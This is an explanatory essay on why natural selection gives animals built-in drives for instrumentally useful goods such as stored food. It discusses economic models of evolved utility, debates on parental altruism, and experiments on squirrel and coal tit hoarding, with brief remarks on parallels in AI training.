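# Why natural selection gives animals separate drives for useful things, and whether AI training does the same

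## What a separate drive is and why its existence needs explaining

Animals put a lot of effort into things that do not benefit them directly. A squirrel buries nuts that it will not eat for months, a monkey works for hours at a mechanical puzzle with no food inside, and a hen fights for a higher place in the flock. Stored food, knowledge and rank are instrumentally useful goods, meaning that each helps an animal only by leading to something else. They ultimately contribute to fitness, which is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. Natural selection is the process by which inherited designs with higher fitness become common.

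A drive is a lasting motivation toward one kind of thing, such as hunger for food, that does not depend on working out what the thing is good for. A separate drive, or dedicated drive, is a drive for one instrumentally useful good. It has its own triggers, and it persists when the good is no longer useful. Biologists, psychologists and economists have asked which motives fit that description and why natural selection would produce them. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face a similar question, because a system trained toward a score might keep pursuing a usual means to that score after it no longer helps.

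### The puzzle

If only descendants count for selection, it is odd that selection did not build animals to want descendants and nothing else. Such an animal would still eat, explore and compete, but only as far as these things led to offspring. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the economists Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why the human utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an individual wants them, contains anything besides offspring. People plainly care about food, warmth and prestige for their own sake. They also give up expected children for other things, as in the demographic transition, when fertility fell while incomes rose. Rayo and Robson offer the transition only as prima facie evidence, and they are right to be cautious, because a few well-provided children can leave more grandchildren than many poor ones.

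Wanting the means to an end looks like a worse design than wanting the end itself. A means is a proxy, something an animal pursues in place of the end it usually leads to, and it can stop leading there. An animal that wants the proxy then keeps putting effort into it, while an animal that wants only descendants, and knows what produces them, stops at once. Rayo and Robson's explanation is roughly that inborn wants carry information from a lineage's long past that no single animal could gather.

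### Why a trait spread and how it works

Biologists have long distinguished between proximate and ultimate causes. The biologist Ernst Mayr named them in 1961, using bird migration as his example, as Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* recounts. Proximate causes explain how a bird's brain steers it south, while ultimate causes explain how its ancestors came to migrate at all. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that biologists use "ultimate" for both a trait's history and its function, and recommends dropping the word. For drives, these two meanings are closely related, since the ultimate question is what a trait did in past generations that made its bearers leave more descendants. The proximate question is what happens inside the animal now.

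Much of the puzzle comes from confusing what evolution favors with what an animal wants. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, point out that because evolution tends to increase fitness, people call fitness evolution's "goal" and then assume it must be the organism's goal too. But selection influences a squirrel's decision about a nut only through the mechanisms it produced by acting on earlier squirrels. "Hoarders survived the winter" may be a good ultimate explanation of hoarding, but we can't infer from it what, if anything, the hoarder wants.

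Other evolutionary writers gave present fitness a bigger role. Tooby and Cosmides quote the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the different social strategies within a species could all come from following one underlying rule, such as raising as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances. Taken as a literal description of the animal's machinery, this comes close to a single built-in want. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replies that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. An essay on the site Read the Sequences makes the same point using the example of cheap chocolate, and adopts Tooby and Cosmides's phrase that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers".

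It is hard to tell whether an animal wants an end or the means to it by watching the animal in the environment where it evolved. As long as the means still leads to the end, the animal will behave in much the same way whichever it wants.

### One squirrel, one nut

A fox squirrel storing a hazelnut in October digs, tamps the nut down with its front teeth and covers the spot with leaves and loose soil. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* (Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues, 2014) describes this sequence in detail. At least three kinds of mechanism could produce the behavior, and they correspond loosely to possibilities that Rayo and Robson compare.

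The squirrel might have a fixed reflex, a rule that links a situation directly to a movement. If it has a nut in its mouth and a full stomach, it digs. It doesn't need to want anything or know about winter. Rayo and Robson imagine the extreme case, an automaton with the best action for every circumstance built in. It would do perfectly well if the list of actions were complete. They doubt that it could be, and guess, in an argument they call speculative, that an animal able to draw inferences manages more efficiently than one with an immense inborn list.

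The squirrel might instead be a planner with a single final goal, which is to have descendants. It buries the nut because it has worked out that the nut will feed it in February, that the meal will help it survive until spring, and that it can breed if it survives. If it learned that any of these steps would fail, it would stop burying nuts. But such a planner has to know a great deal. Rayo and Robson give the example of human mates, whose immune systems may suit each other well or badly, with consequences for their children. Nobody is born knowing this, but people seem to find the smell of compatible mates attractive.

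The remaining possibility is a learner with several built-in wants. This squirrel likes eating, being warm and perhaps having a nut underground. Nothing in its mind represents descendants. It learns from experience which trees drop nuts and which neighbours steal, and uses this to get more of what it already wants. Rayo and Robson call such wants primary and contrast them with secondary wants, such as the want for money, which people value for what it brings.

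Observing real squirrels does not settle whether they bury nuts because they plan ahead or because they have a built-in want to. Delgado and colleagues handed nuts one at a time to 23 free-ranging fox squirrels on the Berkeley campus, alternating five peanuts with five hazelnuts. The squirrels carried a hazelnut, which is heavier and keeps better, for about 34 seconds on average before eating or burying it, and a peanut for about 17. A burial took about 42 seconds in summer, when food is scarce, and 21 in autumn. These differences rule out the simplest kind of reflex, which runs identically every time, but they do not establish planning, because a built-in want can also vary in strength, as appetite does.

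### Reward, value and training

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, has more exact terms for these designs. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation; the reflex squirrel has a policy and little else. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and these numbers are the reward that a learning agent seeks. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare them to primary reward in animals, which is in place before learning starts and which experience does not remove. A learned value, by contrast, is an estimate, built up by experience, of how much primary reward a situation will lead to.

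Learned value is the main rival explanation for anything that looks like a separate drive. The psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory Singh and colleagues review, traced all motivation to a few needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. On his theory, animals come to want other things because those things have occurred together with the relief of those needs. A squirrel, for example, would like burying nuts because burying them has led to eating.

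An invented example shows how the two come apart. Suppose a squirrel's estimate of what a burial is worth stands at 8, and after each burial the estimate moves halfway toward what the burial actually brought (ignoring the months between burial and meal):

new value = old value + ½ × (reward received − old value)

Then thieves begin taking every nut. If all 8 came from meals, the estimate halves each time and approaches zero. If 2 of the 8 came from a primary reward for the act of burying, the estimate levels off at 2. The table also includes a slow learner, which is rewarded only by meals but whose estimate moves only a tenth of the way toward zero each time.

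| Burials since the thefts began | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals only, fast learner | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Meals only, slow learner | 8 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Primary reward of 2 for burying, fast learner | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

After four burials, the slow learner, which has no built-in liking for burying, values it more than twice as highly as the squirrel with a built-in liking. By the twentieth burial, the squirrel with the built-in liking values it more. If learning stopped on the day the thieves arrived, the estimate would stay at 8 permanently.

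That last case matters for AI. Many AI systems store their policy in a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient-based training changes the weights in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's score, then shifts the weight in the direction that improves the score. When the score comes from a reward function, that function is usually part of the training program, not the network. The network keeps only the resulting weights. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, a preference stored in them cannot fade the way the squirrel's estimate does, although the network may still respond to new information in its input.

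### Three tests

The first test is early appearance, meaning that the animal pursues the good before it could have learned that the good is useful. Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth. That leaves little time for them to have learned to value exploration by associating it with food. The review *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that young ravens and scrub-jays place objects in the ground or push them into it before they can retrieve a fully hidden item on their own, so they can hardly have benefited from a store yet. But these are only the movements of hoarding, and functional hoarding comes later, so the finding does not establish an inborn desire for stores.

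Experimenters often isolate an animal to try to keep it ignorant of a behaviour's payoff. In the nineteenth century Douglas Spalding raised swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings, and the birds flew shortly after release. Daniel Lehrman, a student of the psychologist T. C. Schneirla, objected in 1953 that isolation removes some experiences but leaves others in place, as Kohn describes in a 2024 essay on Schneirla. Isolation can show that an experience was unnecessary, but it is hard to use it to show which experiences were necessary. This objection seriously weakens sweeping claims that a behaviour is innate. It is less of a problem for the test of early appearance, which requires only that the animal had never encountered the payoff. Failing the test proves little, because some drives, such as sexual interest, mature late.

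The second test, persistence, is whether the animal keeps pursuing something once the benefit has gone. Singh and colleagues report that the chance to explore stays rewarding without fresh pairing with food or another primary reward, whereas a learned reward stops being rewarding unless the pairing recurs often. As the table shows, a well-learned habit can pass this test for a while, and so can a planner that has not yet learned about the thieves. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025) found in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* that coal tits will hide nuts soaked in bitter quinine, but a few sessions of that could be a habit left over from a lifetime of good nuts. The animal needs both time and a real opportunity to learn that things have changed. An animal that gives up may still have a separate drive, if the effort now outweighs it. A built-in reward of 2 will not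 make a squirrel dig if the effort of digging counts as 3 against it.

A change in environment can provide this test for a whole species. Symons calls such changes natural experiments, and thinks that the sugar, salt and fat in fast food may reveal more about human appetite than a hunter-gatherer diet does. He also describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, to whom tobacco and cannabis were recent arrivals. Some Efe walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last 12 hours, and heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food. This case shows how far behaviour can depart from fitness when something new acts on mechanisms that evolved without it, though it isn't an example of a separate drive for a useful thing, because tobacco was never useful.

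The third test is whether the pursuit has its own trigger or mechanism. Jacobs (1991) fed grey squirrels 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts before an experiment on caching, because squirrels do not cache until they are full. So hunger does not trigger the burying. But an animal planning for winter would also eat its fill and store the rest. A separate trigger is the strongest evidence of a separate drive when it starts the behaviour in situations where a planner could see no use for it.

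A plain reflex can pass all three tests, since it may be present from birth, ignore payoffs and have a trigger. But it doesn't let an animal choose how to get what it is after. The psychologist Philip Teitelbaum therefore proposed that a motivated animal should be able to learn an arbitrary action to reach its goal. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes this criterion in connection with the appetite of sodium-starved rats for salt. Singh and colleagues report that monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. This meets the criterion for curiosity, because pressing a bar is not part of any reflex for looking out of windows. A squirrel that digs when it has a nut has not yet met the criterion, because a reflex would produce the same digging.

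## Why selection attaches wants to food and child care, not only to descendants

Economists have given the most exact explanations of why selection would produce separate drives. They start from the point that an animal that wanted only descendants would often misjudge how to get them. A built-in want for food, for example, can compensate for such mistakes.

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) first acknowledge that an animal that fully understood how its world works would do best if it wanted only descendants, because any extra desire for food would sometimes make it eat when it should not. They then model what changes when the animal understands less.

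### One decision with poor information

An animal finds some food and either accepts or rejects it. Its chance of surviving long enough to reproduce is p if it accepts the food and q if it rejects it. Both chances vary between occasions, since a rival may be guarding the food or a drought may make it dangerous to go hungry. The animal cannot observe p or q, but it receives a noisy signal about each. It uses the same rule to turn each signal into an estimate, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other.

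The animal wants two things. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of accepting is worth y, whatever happens afterwards. Individuals inherit different values of y, and the value that brings the most success spreads through the population. Write Δ for the true difference, p − q, and δ for the animal's estimate of it. The best policy would be to accept whenever Δ is above zero. What the animal does is accept whenever

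y + δ > 0

So if y is 0.2, it takes food that it expects to lower its chances by less than 0.2.

To find the best y, suppose that a mutation raises y slightly. On most occasions nothing changes, because the animal was already clearly for or against the food. The mutation matters only when the animal was on the verge of accepting, with δ just below −y. If accepting is the better choice on average on those occasions, the mutants gain and y rises over the generations. If it is the worse choice, y falls. So y settles where accepting and rejecting are equally good, on average, for an animal that is undecided:

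average Δ on occasions when δ = −y is 0

This is Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1. It implies that y should be zero only if, when the animal thinks the two choices are equally good, they are equally good on average. The animal can be badly wrong when it thinks one choice is better and still need no want for food. For example, an animal that thinks a meal will raise its chances by 0.9, when the true figure is 0.3, would also eat if it knew the true figure.

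Samuelson and Swinkels expect this condition to fail nearly always. In one of their examples, an animal perceives exactly how good eating would be, but its signal about not eating is pure noise, and its true chance if it doesn't eat is always one third. It trusts both signals equally, and its best y is one third. A better rule for reading signals could lower the best y to zero. But if the true chance without eating is sometimes a quarter or a half instead, the same rule will be wrong on those occasions, and wants are useful again.

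### Why worse information calls for a stronger want

The simplest version of the model is a straight line. Suppose that the average true difference is

average Δ = a + bδ

Here a is the average true benefit of accepting when the animal estimates no difference between the options, and b is how much that average changes for each unit change in the estimate. If b is small, the estimate gives the animal little information about the true benefit. Setting the average to zero at δ = −y gives y = a/b. The table uses a = 0.05 and compares a fairly well-informed animal with a poorly informed one.

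| Animal's estimate, δ | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | Best y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average if b = 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| True average if b = 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

In the column where the animal expects to lose 0.3 by eating, the well-informed animal is right to refuse, because it would lose 0.10 on average. The poorly informed animal would gain 0.02 by eating, since its pessimism is mostly noise. It needs a want strong enough to outweigh its own judgement, and a y of 0.5 is enough. As b approaches zero, selection favours taking the action almost regardless of what the animal thinks. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can decide not to blink for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have good information that not blinking is wise.

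The want corrects an error and does not measure how valuable the act is. In the column for +0.4, both animals overestimate the food. If most food looked that good to them, they would overestimate food on average, yet selection would still give them an extra want for it, because overestimates do no harm when eating is the right choice anyway. Even an extremely valuable act needs no want of its own if the animal already judges it well. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, an animal that likes sex and knows what behaviour leads to it gains nothing from also liking courtship.

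In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, wants fill gaps in an animal's predictions, and the usefulness of an act cannot be inferred directly from how much the animal wants it. But they point out that y = a/b rises with a, so very useful acts will tend to carry strong wants. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that wants fill these gaps but deny that wants are therefore unrelated to fitness. If an animal underestimated good actions and overestimated bad ones, for instance, the corrections would correlate with fitness. Their logic is right, but Samuelson and Swinkels do not claim that wants and fitness are unrelated.

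Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain why wants might have their own triggers. They compare going hunting with eating a steak that is already there. A hunter often has good information about whether a trip is too dangerous, but poor information about whether it is safe to skip a meal, because years of plenty reveal little about the next famine. One fixed liking for steak would be too weak at the table or too strong before the hunt. In their numerical example, based on this contrast, the best push toward accepting an option is 3/8 when it is in plain view and 1/8 when it isn't. Selection could produce this difference by making an animal feel worse when it leaves visible food uneaten, which would make the sight of food a trigger in its own right.

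An animal with a want of this kind keeps pursuing a good after it stops being useful, but only up to a point. The animal's y stays fixed for life. If the food becomes useless and the animal finds this out, its estimate δ falls, and it stops eating once δ drops below −y. It therefore takes much more evidence that the food is useless to stop the poorly informed animal in the table than the well-informed one.

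### What a lineage has been through and what an individual can see

Samuelson and Swinkels's animal misreads its signals, whereas the individual in Rayo and Robson's model reasons correctly from everything it observes. However, its best action depends on both s, which it cannot observe, and t, which it can. The variable s stands for facts that have stayed the same over many generations, such as that fatty food supplies energy and that sunlight helps the body make vitamin D. The variable t stands for local and recent facts, such as where the prey is, how strong it looks and what else there is to eat.

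Selection cannot tell anyone what s is. It can, however, shape an inborn utility function around s, because individuals with badly fitting wants left fewer descendants in every generation. Rayo and Robson's main theorem concerns a utility function with two parts:

utility = fitness + an extra reward that depends on the action and on s

They prove that, with the right extra reward, the individual always chooses what someone who knew both s and t would choose. The proof assumes that each action has diminishing returns, that better circumstances call for more of every action, and that doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile.

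The extra reward can be worked out separately for each amount of an action. Given s, some local information t would make that amount exactly right. An individual that has t but not s will usually think that a little more or a little less would be better. The extra reward is set to cancel this mistaken pull with an equal pull the other way. When this holds for every amount, the individual chooses the right amount whatever it observes.

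Rayo and Robson's simplest example puts numbers on the pull. Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance between what the individual does and the unknown ideal, and that s and t are independent noisy readings of that ideal. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the total precision that belongs to s. The best action is then λs + (1 − λ)t, and a utility function that produces it is

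utility = fitness − λ/(1 − λ) × (action − s)²

Suppose an animal is putting on fat before winter. Its lineage's history suggests gaining 10 kilograms, and this autumn's local signs suggest 4. If history is three times as precise as the local signs, λ is 0.75 and the best amount is 8.5 kilograms. An individual that cared only about fitness, and knew only the local signs, would stop at 4. The extra term, with a weight of 3, raises the amount to 8.5. If λ were 0.1, the weight would be about 0.11 and the individual would stop at 4.6.

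Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. There is hardly ever a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so an inborn fear of one rarely misleads anyone. But there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker's own judgment on the bank is a better guide than any inherited rule. In a 2014 revision, they say more bluntly that an individual's ignorance of an outcome's significance determines how strongly it wants that outcome.

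Neither model shows that selection had to use wants. Rayo and Robson admit that inborn knowledge of s would have led to the same choices, and they suggest that we may have wants instead because of an accident of ancestry. The philosopher Schulz (2014) warns more generally about arguments that treat fitness and utility as one quantity, since he thinks the step from one to the other is convincing only in special cases. Both models also give the individual a want for reproductive success and then add other wants to it. Squirrels presumably don't want reproductive success, and the models don't explain why.

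### Too few births to learn from

Arthur Robson had already proposed an explanation for that in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001). He considers an animal that learns by trial and error and asks which results it should count as good. Selection favours producing offspring, but an animal has few of them and luck affects each birth, so an animal that judged its choices by its births would often draw the wrong lesson.

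Robson and Robalino (2025) give a small example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. For option B, the probabilities are reversed. An animal tries each option once, then sticks with whichever produced more, picking at random if they tie. It ends up with B, the worse option, one time in three. Animals born with a liking for A average 5/3 offspring, while the experimenters average 14/9, not counting offspring from the trials themselves. This gap compounds, so after ten generations a line born with the liking would be about twice as large as a line of experimenters that started at the same size.

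More trials improve the animal's choices only slowly. If it could try each option five times, it would still choose wrongly about one time in seven, and many animals would be near the end of their breeding lives by then.

Food gives much faster feedback. Robson describes a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two feeding options with unknown chances of success, a "two-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. The birds gave up some food early to find out which option was better, and came within 5 percent of the highest possible return. A bird can test both options in an afternoon because it gets a result from every attempt.

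This suggests that animals inherit a scale that converts food into reward according to how many offspring that much food has typically produced, and that each individual learns where the food is. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) found that an animal with such a scale can adapt quickly to unknown odds using only a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probability. He also proved that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must behave as if it contained this scale. In this account, the animal's wants don't include offspring, which are reflected only in the scale.

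Robson compares the scale to how the chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves. The program could not calculate to the end of a game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the pieces and the position. The weight on each piece could come from analysing many complete games. A program that looks only a few moves ahead plays better if it gives winning a queen a high score, even though that doesn't in itself win the game.

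A scale also requires storing less information. An animal would need 4,950 inborn answers to cover every pair among 100 foods, but only 100 numbers to rank them, one for each food.

Robson's argument fits solitary animals best. People can watch their neighbours' children as well as their own, so a group whose members shared what they saw could learn from many more births than any one parent has. That might weaken the argument for some human wants, although a group would probably still struggle to trace a baby's health to one nutrient among dozens.

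### Wanting a child to do well

The same problem is more serious for parental care, because a parent that gives up on its young may have no descendants at all. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson ask what kind of desire makes human parents look after their children. A parent might want the child to do well for its own sake, which they call altruism. Or a parent might care only about its own pleasure and pain, but feel bad when the child is in trouble and help in order to feel better. They call this hedonism. A parent could also have both motives. Sober and Wilson see no reason why altruism would have used more energy or been less likely to arise than hedonism, so they base their argument on reliability, meaning how dependably each kind of motivation leads to care.

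The philosopher Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, separates Sober and Wilson's case into four arguments and finds three of them weak. Two concern the link from believing that a child needs help to feeling distress. Sober and Wilson say that the link will sometimes fail, and that the distress must be strong enough for relieving it to matter more to the parent than ice cream or a massage. Stich answers that fear works through the same kind of link. A tiger on the path has to frighten people far more than the prospect of a stubbed toe, and selection produced that difference. Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both motives has a backup if one fails. Stich replies that backups use up resources, which is why people do not have a spare heart.

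Stich takes their remaining argument much more seriously. Suppose a hedonist parent helps its child and does not feel better. If it learns from experience, it will be less inclined to help next time. The squirrel likewise came to value burying nuts less after thieves took them, but when a parent becomes less inclined to help, its child could die. A parent that wants its child to do well does not have this problem, because its desire does not depend on believing that helping feels good.

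Stich replies that the hedonist's belief might not be an ordinary belief. People have some belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that evidence hardly changes. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot observe in themselves, and believing a completely mistaken theory of those rules does not change how they speak. If "helping will make me feel better" were a sub-doxastic state, a hedonist parent would go on helping even if it repeatedly failed to make the parent feel better. The altruist would then be no more reliable than the hedonist, so selection would not favor the altruist on that ground.

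In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Armin Schulz defends Sober and Wilson against Stich's concerns. He argues that some of these concerns rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support Stich's conclusions. Stich goes further in a later conference abstract, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013). He says it may be too early to explain psychological altruism at all, because it is far from clear that it exists.

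Stich's objection weakens the case for altruism, but it leaves intact the idea that selection can protect an important want from discouraging experience, and even relies on that idea. The hedonist parent already has an inborn pain that only a child's trouble sets off, and Stich's version adds a belief that experience cannot remove. Such a parent is very hard to tell by its behavior from one that simply wants the child to be well, because both would go on caring after caring stopped bringing any relief.

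The drawback of such protection is that the animal also ignores discouraging evidence when it is accurate. In the economists' models, a strong want still does better than a judgement that responds to evidence when that evidence is very noisy. A parent's feeling of relief, for example, is a very noisy sign of whether care helped the child survive, which corresponds to a small b in the linear example.

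### Is a taste easier to evolve than the knowledge behind it?

All of these explanations assume that selection can make an animal like something more easily than it can make the animal understand why the thing is good. If that were false, selection could have built animals that know about nutrition and want only descendants.

Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption with the example of carrots. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the chemistry that connects carrots with survival. The liking is one quantity, and small mutations can raise or lower it. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A would need a brain that represents the vitamin, its effects on the body and how those effects influence reproduction, and a mutation that supplied only one piece of this would probably be useless. Samuelson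 and Swinkels estimate that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition fills thousands and would probably still guide eating less well than taste does.

The example of grammar, however, also counts against them. If people are born knowing some grammar, then selection can build in knowledge. Stich also cites the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who hold that infants are born with expectations about how physical objects behave, which is the same for everyone everywhere. So the assumption seems safest for long, detailed knowledge, like nutrition, and weaker for a few general facts.

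An animal must also be able to recognise what it has a taste for. A liking for carrots is easy to evolve partly because the tongue and nose already tell foods apart. A liking for high rank would require the animal to keep track of who gives way to whom, which already takes a fair amount of knowledge. Samuelson and Swinkels accordingly say that selection can attach a want only to something that reliably stimulates the senses.

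There is some evidence that wants evolved before planning. Robson notes that the brain's reward centres are evolutionarily old, while the frontal lobes, which people use for deliberate decisions, grew large more recently. Korb and Brumley propose the same order because acting on a feeling requires neither memory nor learning. They call this speculative, and the age of a brain region is only weak evidence of what it did in distant ancestors. If the order is right, selection added planning to animals that already had wants, so it never chose between those animals and planners without wants.

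Korb and Brumley also simulated tastes and knowledge evolving together. Each agent inherited a liking for one of two actions, along with estimates of how often each action would produce offspring. In one set of runs, the agents began by underestimating the first action, and their liking for it started to evolve at step 150 of 501. The liking reached an average of 0.71 when the estimates never evolved, 0.56 when they began evolving at the same step, and 0.40 when they evolved from the start. Agents with more time to evolve knowledge therefore evolved weaker tastes, as we would expect if tastes fill gaps in knowledge. But the simulation can't show that tastes are easier to evolve than knowledge, because its "knowledge" was just two numbers that mutated as readily as the liking did. The case for carrots depends on real knowledge being far more complicated.

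### Which goods should get their own drive

One prediction of the models is that an animal should have a separate drive for a good whose benefit comes too late, or too rarely, for the animal to learn about it. Food stores are a clear candidate. A squirrel born in spring has to store nuts before it has lived through a winter, and if it waits to learn what happens without a store, it may starve. Exploration is another candidate, since knowledge may become useful months later in a way that nothing suggested at the time. Samuelson and Swinkels do not model exploration directly, however, because the animal in their model cannot seek better information.

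For selection to attach a want to a good, the good should also have been useful for a very long time, in a way that individuals could not work out for themselves. This favours broad drives over narrow ones. If storing food has long been useful but the best hiding places have changed every few years, selection should attach the want to storing food, and animals should learn where to hide it. There should be no inborn want for money, because money is recent and its uses are easy to learn.

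Selection should give an animal a drive for a thing when the animal can't work out for itself what the thing is useful for. People are good at finding ways to get sex but poor at calculating its effect on their descendants, so they have a drive for sex itself and not for each step towards it. If an animal can see what a thing is for, the models predict that it will value the thing only through learning.

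How firmly a drive resists evidence should depend on how much harm an animal suffers in learning from a mistake. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes where one crossing in a thousand ends in a fatal bite and the rest are harmless. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills twice in a thousand meals and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but the eater nearly always survives the first meal and learns to avoid it, whereas safe crossings give no warning of the snakes. Selection should therefore produce a fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance, and leave people free to try mushrooms. By the same reasoning, selection would produce a strong, stubborn urge to hoard wherever a hard winter kills most of the animals that didn't store food.

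These predictions are easy to abuse because nobody can measure how well an animal's ancestors judged the value of food or shelter. A writer who finds a strong want can always suppose that the ancestors judged badly. The predictions become testable when someone measures the judgement separately from the want, for example by comparing species that differ in how much their young can learn from adults before the first winter. The species whose young learn more should have the weaker inborn urge.

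The drive for rank is the hardest to predict. A dominant animal often eats first and gets the benefit within minutes, so a subordinate could easily learn the value of rank. If that is the main benefit, the models predict no separate drive, but if the main benefit is extra offspring years later, they predict a strong one. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that the best want for one animal does not depend on what the others want. This may be roughly true of eating carrots, but it can't be true of rank, because one animal rises only if another falls. Rayo and Robson sketch how wants could come to depend on other people's choices, but only because those choices give information about a shared environment. Their sketch does not include competition for rank.

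## Hoarding: a separate urge or foresight?

Stored food is the easiest useful thing to count, because an experimenter can empty the hiding places. Biologists call a hidden store a cache. Hamsters carry food to a single larder they can defend, while many tits and jays hide each item in a different place. Both kinds of hoarder store food long before they need it. They might do so because they foresee the need, or because they have a built-in urge to store.

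### When storing food pays

An animal that hides a nut spends time and effort and forgoes a meal, and another animal may eat the nut. In 1978 the biologists Andersson and Krebs argued that hoarding can evolve only if the hoarder is more likely than other animals to recover what it has stored. Careau (2007) cites them to say that hoarding is less beneficial when other animals recover the food, and adds that raiding is more common in open habitats, where birds can find caches by sight.

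An invented flock of five birds shows the reasoning. A nut is worth 1 in winter, and hiding it costs 0.1. If all five birds are equally likely to find the nut, each can expect 0.2 from it. The bird that hid it ends up with 0.1 after paying the cost, and the four that did nothing get 0.2 each, so within this flock the idle birds do better. Now suppose that the hoarder remembers the spot and has a 0.6 chance of recovering the nut, while each neighbour has a 0.1 chance. The hoarder gets 0.5 and the neighbours 0.1. Hoarders do better than their flockmates when

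hoarder's chance of recovery − a neighbour's chance > cost of hiding

The condition may be too strict. Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, modelled a species that lives in groups, as many tits do, and found that hoarding can spread without a special means of recovery, such as memory. The invented flock suggests how that could happen. Even with equal chances, the hoarder gains 0.1, which is more than a bird gets in a flock where nobody hides anything. If most flocks contain no hoarders, a rare hoarder does worse than its own neighbours but better than most of the population.

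In practice, hoarders usually have an advantage over thieves in finding their own caches. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) reports that nutcrackers and jays recover between 50 and 99 percent of their own caches, which they find by sight rather than smell. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* (2001) models groups with dominant and subordinate members, and predicts that dominant animals will store food only if hoarders are better than thieves at finding the hoarders' caches. It also predicts more hoarding in harsher environments.

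There is also some direct evidence that hoarding improves fitness. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels that recovered many stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. The time females spent recovering food had no significant effect on whether they produced a spring litter. The links with weight and survival are correlations, and a healthy squirrel may be better both at finding seeds and at staying alive.

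An individual would find it very hard to learn all this in time. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson point out in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that a Clark's nutcracker may hide a seed in October and eat it up to nine months later. They doubt that ordinary reward learning could work directly even across the 4- and 100-hour delays in their own experiments, because these are far longer than the delays at which other experiments have shown it. Bad winters may also be too rare to learn from. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, poor information of this kind calls for a stronger want. Many hoarders also recover food within hours or days, so they do get quick feedback about whether a hiding place is safe, but it doesn't teach them what a store is worth in a famine.

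### Coal tits and bitter nuts

O'Hagan and colleagues began their experiments on bitter nuts by accident, while trying to teach wild-caught coal tits, small European songbirds, which side of a feeder held a good piece of peanut. The other side held a piece soaked in bitter quinine. The birds never learned which side to choose, but they did something odd with the bitter pieces.

Seven birds supplied data, and the pieces were only 1 to 2 millimetres across. Once a bird had taken a piece, this is what became of it, on average:

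| Fate of the piece | Normal | Bitter |
|---|---|---|
| Eaten completely | 71% | 22% |
| Hoarded | 16% | 45% |
| Dropped and left | 12% | 32% |

The birds clearly disliked the bitter pieces. But when they left a piece unfinished, they hoarded it equally often whether or not it was bitter, a little over half the time. They could instead have dropped a bitter piece and gone back for something better.

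A second study with six of the birds complicates this. O'Hagan and colleagues offered larger pieces, about 5 millimetres across, which the birds rarely finished. The birds hoarded 66 percent of the normal pieces and 55 percent of the bitter ones. The gap was wider among unfinished pieces, where they hoarded 89 percent of the normal ones and 64 percent of the bitter ones. They left 36 percent of the bitter pieces on the floor, compared with 8 percent of the normal ones. Half an hour later the birds were equally likely to retrieve either kind, and they hid two-thirds of the retrieved pieces again.

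In a third study, the experimenters dyed the pieces so that the birds could see which were bitter. Only three birds learned the colours well enough to take part, and none picked up a bitter piece. So the birds in the earlier studies probably discovered the taste only after picking up the nut.

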